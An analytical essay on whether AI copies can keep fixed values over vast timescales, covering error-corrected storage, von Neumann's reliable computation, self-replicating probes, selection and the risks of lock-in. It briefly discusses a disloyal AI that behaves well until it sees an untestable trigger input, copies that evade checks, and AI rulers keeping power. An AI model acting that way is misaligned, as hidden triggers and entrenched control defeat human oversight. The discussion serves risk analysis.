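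## Can copies be kept the same, and should they be?

Copies of an AI drift apart partly because preventing it takes time and hardware that developers would rather use for other things. An organisation that cared enough could store the weights with heavy error correction, run every calculation several times and reset each copy often. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such methods could keep AI systems pursuing one set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Engineers can already copy a file almost without error, but it is much less certain that a system that keeps learning would go on applying the file as its makers intended, and people disagree about whether it should.

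### The argument for lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They call a civilisation's values locked in when its powerful members are very unlikely to adopt others. Past regimes ended because foreign armies invaded, leaders died or soldiers joined a coup. AI systems needn't age, and an institution that gave all its essential work to loyal AI systems wouldn't depend on human supporters. Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be feasible, but mostly leave open whether it is likely or desirable.

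Values could also survive in more detail than before. The people who wrote the Bible left a text, and nobody can ask them about technologies invented since. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that had discussed many borderline cases with its founders, and consult it about new ones. That mind would be a file, so the plan depends first on how well machines can copy and store files.

### A hundred copies in a row

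Suppose an AI takes up 10¹⁰ bits, the size of a model with 625 million weights in a 16-bit format, and each bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of flipping whenever a machine copies the file. The chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%.

If each machine copies the file from the machine before it, the chance that the hundredth copy is still perfect is e^(−1), or about 37%. In the other 63% of such chains, at least one bit has changed, and every later copy inherits the change. After 1,000 copies, only about one chain in 22,000 is intact.

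Now suppose each machine checks its file's checksum against the original's before copying the file. With a good 256-bit checksum, a damaged file passes by chance about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. If the previous machine still has an intact file, it can send another copy, which adds about 1% to the copying. Practically every lineage is then intact after 100 copies.

If no intact file is available, the checksum detects the damage but can't repair it, so the lineage has to stop. Only 37% of lineages then get through 100 copies, the same share as before, but all of those are intact. Stopped lineages are easy to replace if every machine makes several copies. With two copies each, the number of intact files grows by a factor of 1.98 per generation instead of 2.

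The reference checksum has to come from the original file. If each machine calculated the reference from its own copy, a damaged copy would still match. For the same reason, a checksum calculated from a misleading summary can't be used to detect that the summary is misleading.

### A billion years of storage

Files can also decay between copies. In an online reply to a reader, Finnveden estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day, a figure for ordinary working memory. In his scheme, a computer stores several copies of every bit and, once a day, resets them all to the majority value.

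With three copies of each bit, the group fails only if two of them flip on the same day. The chance of that is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²² per day, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over the 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a bit's stored value changes in a billion years | Expected changes in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Almost every bit |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 2 million |
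| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | About 0.0001 |

Without the daily reset, a vote among five copies would be little better than a guess after a billion years, because each physical copy of a bit would have flipped between five and six times on average. Gács (1986) makes the same point about computation with unreliable parts, where stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

Earthquakes and accidental deletions can destroy a whole site at once. Finnveden therefore considers storing the data at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and each replaced within a day. The chance that at least one site is working at all times over a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but a small one for a few crucial files, such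 as the minds of its main decision-makers.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that someone keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for small hardware errors but not for something like a meteor strike, which is at least easy to notice. A software bug could be worse because it can affect many copies without anyone noticing. If the program that resets the bits contains a mistake, it can write the same wrong value into every copy at every site.

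### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A stored mind also has to run, and errors can build up during a long calculation. One remedy is to divide the calculation into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. But the component that compares the results can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a series of lectures at the California Institute of Technology.

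Suppose three machines answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong with probability p. A voting component takes the majority but reverses its output with probability ε. If all the failures are independent, the result is wrong with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If each input is wrong with probability p = 10% and the voting component fails with probability ε = 1%, one majority vote of three inputs reduces the error to 3.7%. If three such results feed another vote, the error falls to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it to just over 1%. If ε is greater than 1/6, repeated voting pushes the error towards 50%, so redundancy helps only if the voting components are reliable enough.

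In this scheme the probability of error can't fall below ε, the probability that the last voting component fails. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each value on a bundle of many wires and never reducing it to a single wire along the way. A few wrong wires don't matter as long as most of the bundle is right, and repeated voting within the bundle stops errors from accumulating. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise the result in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*: enough redundancy can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, even though every component sometimes fails.

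The extra hardware needed for error correction grows slowly with the length of a calculation. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a calculation of w steps needs about w log w steps with error correction, so a trillion-step calculation needs only twice as much redundancy per step as a million-step one.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Computer chips are much more accurate than the threshold requires. The greater danger is that their errors may not be independent, so the repeated runs have to take place on different chips.

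### Keeping the meaning

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but it doesn't prevent the program's values from changing as it correctly processes new information. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. Developers could avoid training these tendencies into an AI. But any AI that acts in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb, and if its values are spread through the same network as its knowledge, learning could shift them too.

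A goal stored in a separate file would be easier to protect. Such a compact goal is dangerous when all of it depends on one sign, as the hospital planner's does, but error correction is well suited to protecting a single sign. Error correction doesn't settle what the words or concepts in the goal refer to.

One example of a goal from Finnveden and colleagues is to ensure that a civilisation makes its decisions democratically. Suppose two colonies have identical copies of this goal, and people later learn to copy their own minds. One colony gives every copy a vote, while the other gives each original person one vote to share with their copies. Both can claim to follow the goal. Checksums won't reveal the disagreement, because both copies of the goal are intact.

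Finnveden and colleagues propose starting a fresh copy of the original AI for new or important questions, because that copy has had no opportunity to drift. The institution would tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. Since the choice of facts could influence the judgement, the institution would inform several copies in different ways, let some of them advise on how to inform the others, and then have them discuss the question.

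For routine work, an institution could use AI systems that try to do whatever this slower process would recommend, and reset them often. A system on a long research project can't be reset without losing what it has learned, so other systems that spend less time on the subject would have to approve its results. A majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds would remove random drift, but not a shift that affects all the voters. The programming agents that Saebo and colleagues tested tended to drift in one direction, towards values they already seemed to have.

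Institutions could also test their systems in simulated situations, but some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, a disloyal AI might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. If the testers can't factor the number, they can't construct the test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest close supervision whenever a system meets an input known to be unprecedented, along with tools for examining its internal calculations. They think such tools could probably become good enough, but they are quite uncertain.

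A very cautious institution could go further and forbid any reasoning that might change its values. It could stop philosophical research, or even technological progress, so that its AI systems had little new to learn.

One reader doubted that any filter could recognise every argument that exploits a flaw in a system's reasoning. Resetting the system doesn't solve this, because a fresh copy has the same flaw and may accept the same argument. Finnveden replied that a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative" by confining most AI systems to narrow jobs, letting a few work on engineering and letting none work on anything resembling ethics. He thought this seemed a bad idea. He agreed that it is an open question how reliably civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values would reach the right conclusions. He expected competent ones to succeed, for instance by repeating their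 reasoning under many different conditions.

This reply makes the feasibility claim more convincing but less interesting. A civilisation can probably keep its values if it stops thinking, but if it continues, it has to tell good arguments from bad ones, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident in this part of their case than in the parts about storage and defence. Overall, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

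Another objection is that competition between several powers could prevent any of them from locking in its values. Finnveden accepts that this might happen, but he thinks rivals could also agree on a permanent compromise, or each become stable within its own territory.

### Probes that build worse probes

A perfect file is also little use if the machines that execute it get worse. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) uses this idea to explain why nobody has found alien probes in our solar system. A self-replicating probe would fly to another star, mine an asteroid, build copies of itself and send them onward. Even at 1% of the speed of light, such probes could spread through the galaxy in a few million years. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, and found no sign of one.

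Kowald, a researcher on ageing, compares probes with living cells. Cells build proteins with machines called ribosomes, which contain proteins, so ribosomes help to build new ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation works worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which is called an error catastrophe. Above a critical level of accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable value instead, and living cells normally stay above that level.

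He illustrates the consequences for probes with a simple model. After n generations, a probe's functional state S and the time T it needs to build a copy are

S(n) = qⁿ and T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d),

where q is the share of function that survives each replication, k sets the speed and S_d is the level at which replication stops. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function (q = 0.95), that replication stops at 10% (S_d = 0.1) and that the first copy takes 500 years (k = 425). Since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1, the process ends after 45 generations. If stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100.

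The breakdown follows from the assumption that nothing restores lost quality, because for any q below 1, qⁿ eventually falls below the threshold. If each generation instead loses 5% but then measures its new parts against the digital blueprint and recovers half of the total shortfall, its function settles at about 95%.

Kowald accepts that a probe of this kind is possible but argues that nobody would have reason to build one. Checking parts takes time and extra machinery, so the design that replicates fastest will be too inaccurate to avoid an error catastrophe. Even builders who live for a few thousand years would gain little from probes that reach distant stars tens of thousands of years later. The explanation therefore requires every civilisation to choose weak error correction. A single exception could fill the galaxy with probes. An AI that doesn't age might also care about results much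 further in the future than its makers did.

The probes therefore give little reason to think lock-in is infeasible, since an institution that wanted to last would carry out the checks. But they show a gap in the calculations about storage. Kowald stresses that this decay can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. Identical files can end up in machines of different quality, and a badly built machine may also run its checks incorrectly.

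### Selection among variants

Rare copying errors become more important if some of the altered copies multiply faster than the rest. Suppose one copy in a million multiplies 1% faster per generation. It will be as common as the original after

ln(10⁶) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations.

With a 10% advantage, it needs only about 145. This kind of selection favours whatever spreads, regardless of how it affects the copies' original values.

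Finnveden and colleagues argue that error correction would leave very little variation for selection to act on, because it reduces the rate of low-level copying errors almost to zero. Copies would still vary because they have different experiences, but supervision and frequent resets could keep this variation small. They also mention Robin Hanson's alternative vision, in which space colonisation leads to considerable variation and selection.

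Selection can favour copies that skip these checks. A copy that skips the checksum saves a little time, so it can multiply faster than copies that run it, and its descendants then accumulate errors. Kowald similarly argues that rapid replication favours fewer quality checks, though in his case the designers make the choice. To prevent this, copies would have to check one another and refuse help to any that fail, which is practical within one data centre but much harder between stars.

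### Light years apart

Error-correcting codes can protect a file over any distance, but they can't shorten the delay in sending it. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a question and its answer take more than eight years. Across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, they would take around 200,000 years. A distant colony therefore can't wait for headquarters to approve its decisions. If its AI worked 1,000 times as fast as a human mind, it would gain the equivalent of 10,000 years of experience while waiting ten years for a correction.

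A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could avoid most of this problem by settling a few neighbouring star systems. Finnveden and colleagues expect that even if it spread much further, each expedition could still take stable values with it. If two branches later met and had developed different procedures, they could settle their differences with algorithms both had kept unchanged since separating.

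This argument is convincing for the stored values but weaker for how colonies interpret them. Colonies would face different new questions in a different order, and their early decisions would become precedents, as the first few expense claims do in the urn model. The two colonies that disagree about votes for copied minds could each follow the agreed algorithm and still disagree about whom it allows to take part. They would do better to also carry a stored original mind and let it judge both sets of precedents afresh.

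Isolation could also make differences in values permanent. If an occupied star system is easy to defend and hard to attack, a colony that has drifted can keep its new values even if the others object. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about territories held by humans and aliens. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe is expected to limit travel to a few dozen neighbouring galaxies, and groups that still disagree by then will never settle their differences.

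### What identical copies share

Identical copies have advantages. Each can predict what another will do with the same information by working out what it would do itself, and copies that want the same outcome have little to bargain over. A developer can study one copy closely and apply any repair to all of them. Finnveden also suggests that random errors would be more likely to split a civilisation into quarrelling factions, which a united rival could easily defeat, than to corrupt its values slowly. He compares this with cancer, which rarely makes an animal fitter.

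Even copies with identical values can disagree, though, if each has goals about itself. According to Finnveden and colleagues, copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would seek its own happiness.

Identical copies also share every flaw. Suppose a design has a 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and an organisation can run either 1,000 copies of one design or 1,000 designs whose flaws are independent.

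| | 1,000 copies of one design | 1,000 independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed systems | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is flawed | 0.1% | 63% |
| Chance that more than half are flawed | 0.1% | Practically zero |

The better choice depends on how much damage a single system can do. If any one system could release a deadly virus, the identical copies are far safer, because each extra design is another chance of a fatal mistake. If the systems jointly run an electricity grid that can cope with a few failures, the independent designs are safer. Real systems lie between the two columns, because separately written programs share many errors with each other, as do separately trained models.

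### The case for deliberate diversity

A developer can vary how systems work without deliberately varying their goals. Monitors with different training data and designs can watch for the same dangerous behaviour, and people can investigate the cases where they disagree. Changing the random seed is an easy way to get different answers, but it does little to prevent mistakes that come from shared training text or methods. Varying the data and design should help more, as long as the monitors tend to fail on different cases.

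Diversity of values also insures against choosing the wrong ones. Suppose a civilisation has five candidate sets of values, one of which is right, but doesn't know which. If it picks one for everybody, it has a 20% chance of getting everything right and an 80% chance of getting everything wrong. If it gives each set a fifth of its territory, a fifth is certain to go well. The average share that goes well is the same, but the second plan rules out complete failure and lets people compare the results and change their minds. It also guarantees that four-fifths of the territory starts with the wrong values, which would be terrible if some of those values were cruel.

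Formation Research, an organisation concerned with the risks of lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve values almost perfectly and regards this as a danger. Human regimes have changed partly because their leaders did. Even in North Korea, each succession brought a leader with a different personality and abilities. A digital ruler would remove this source of change. Formation Research therefore suggests ways to make such a system less stable, such as adding random noise to its weights, resetting it regularly and limiting its lifespan.

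Noise seems the least promising of these. Formation Research acknowledges that it would make a system worse at most tasks, when the aim is only to make it worse at keeping power. The experiments on quantized models suggest a further problem. Random errors in the weights tended to cancel out and had little average effect on refusals, so noise might make an AI dictator less competent without changing its aims.

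Finnveden and colleagues recommend resets for preserving values, because a reset returns a system to its original state. A reset can also end a lock-in, but only if the system loses control while it restarts and other people act in that time. A limited lifespan has a similar but longer-lasting effect. However, Formation Research notes that a built-in restart would fail if the system could redesign itself. Both methods also work only if someone installs them before the system takes power.

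A less destructive option is to preserve a procedure for changing values instead of the values themselves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Copies could then hold different opinions while using the same rules to revise them. The rules would need as much protection as any other locked-in value, and copies could still come to interpret them differently, like the colonies with different ideas about voting.

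### When different systems conflict

Systems with different values may do better by sharing resources than by fighting over them. Suppose two systems must divide 100 units of resources, each would win a war half the time, and a war would destroy 20 units. Fighting gives each an average of 0.5 × 80 = 40, so both do better with an equal split, which gives each 50. But if a surprise attack wins 80% of the time, the attacker can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64, which is more than it would get from the split. Each system then has a reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. Two systems that wanted exactly the same outcome would have no reason to strike first, because neither would mind if the other held the resources.

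The problem is trust, since neither side can bind itself to keep the agreement. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could help, because the two sides could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. Both sides would have to be sure that these systems would never drift towards either side's values. The two sides could then keep their different values, but only if the enforcing systems' own values stayed the same in every copy.
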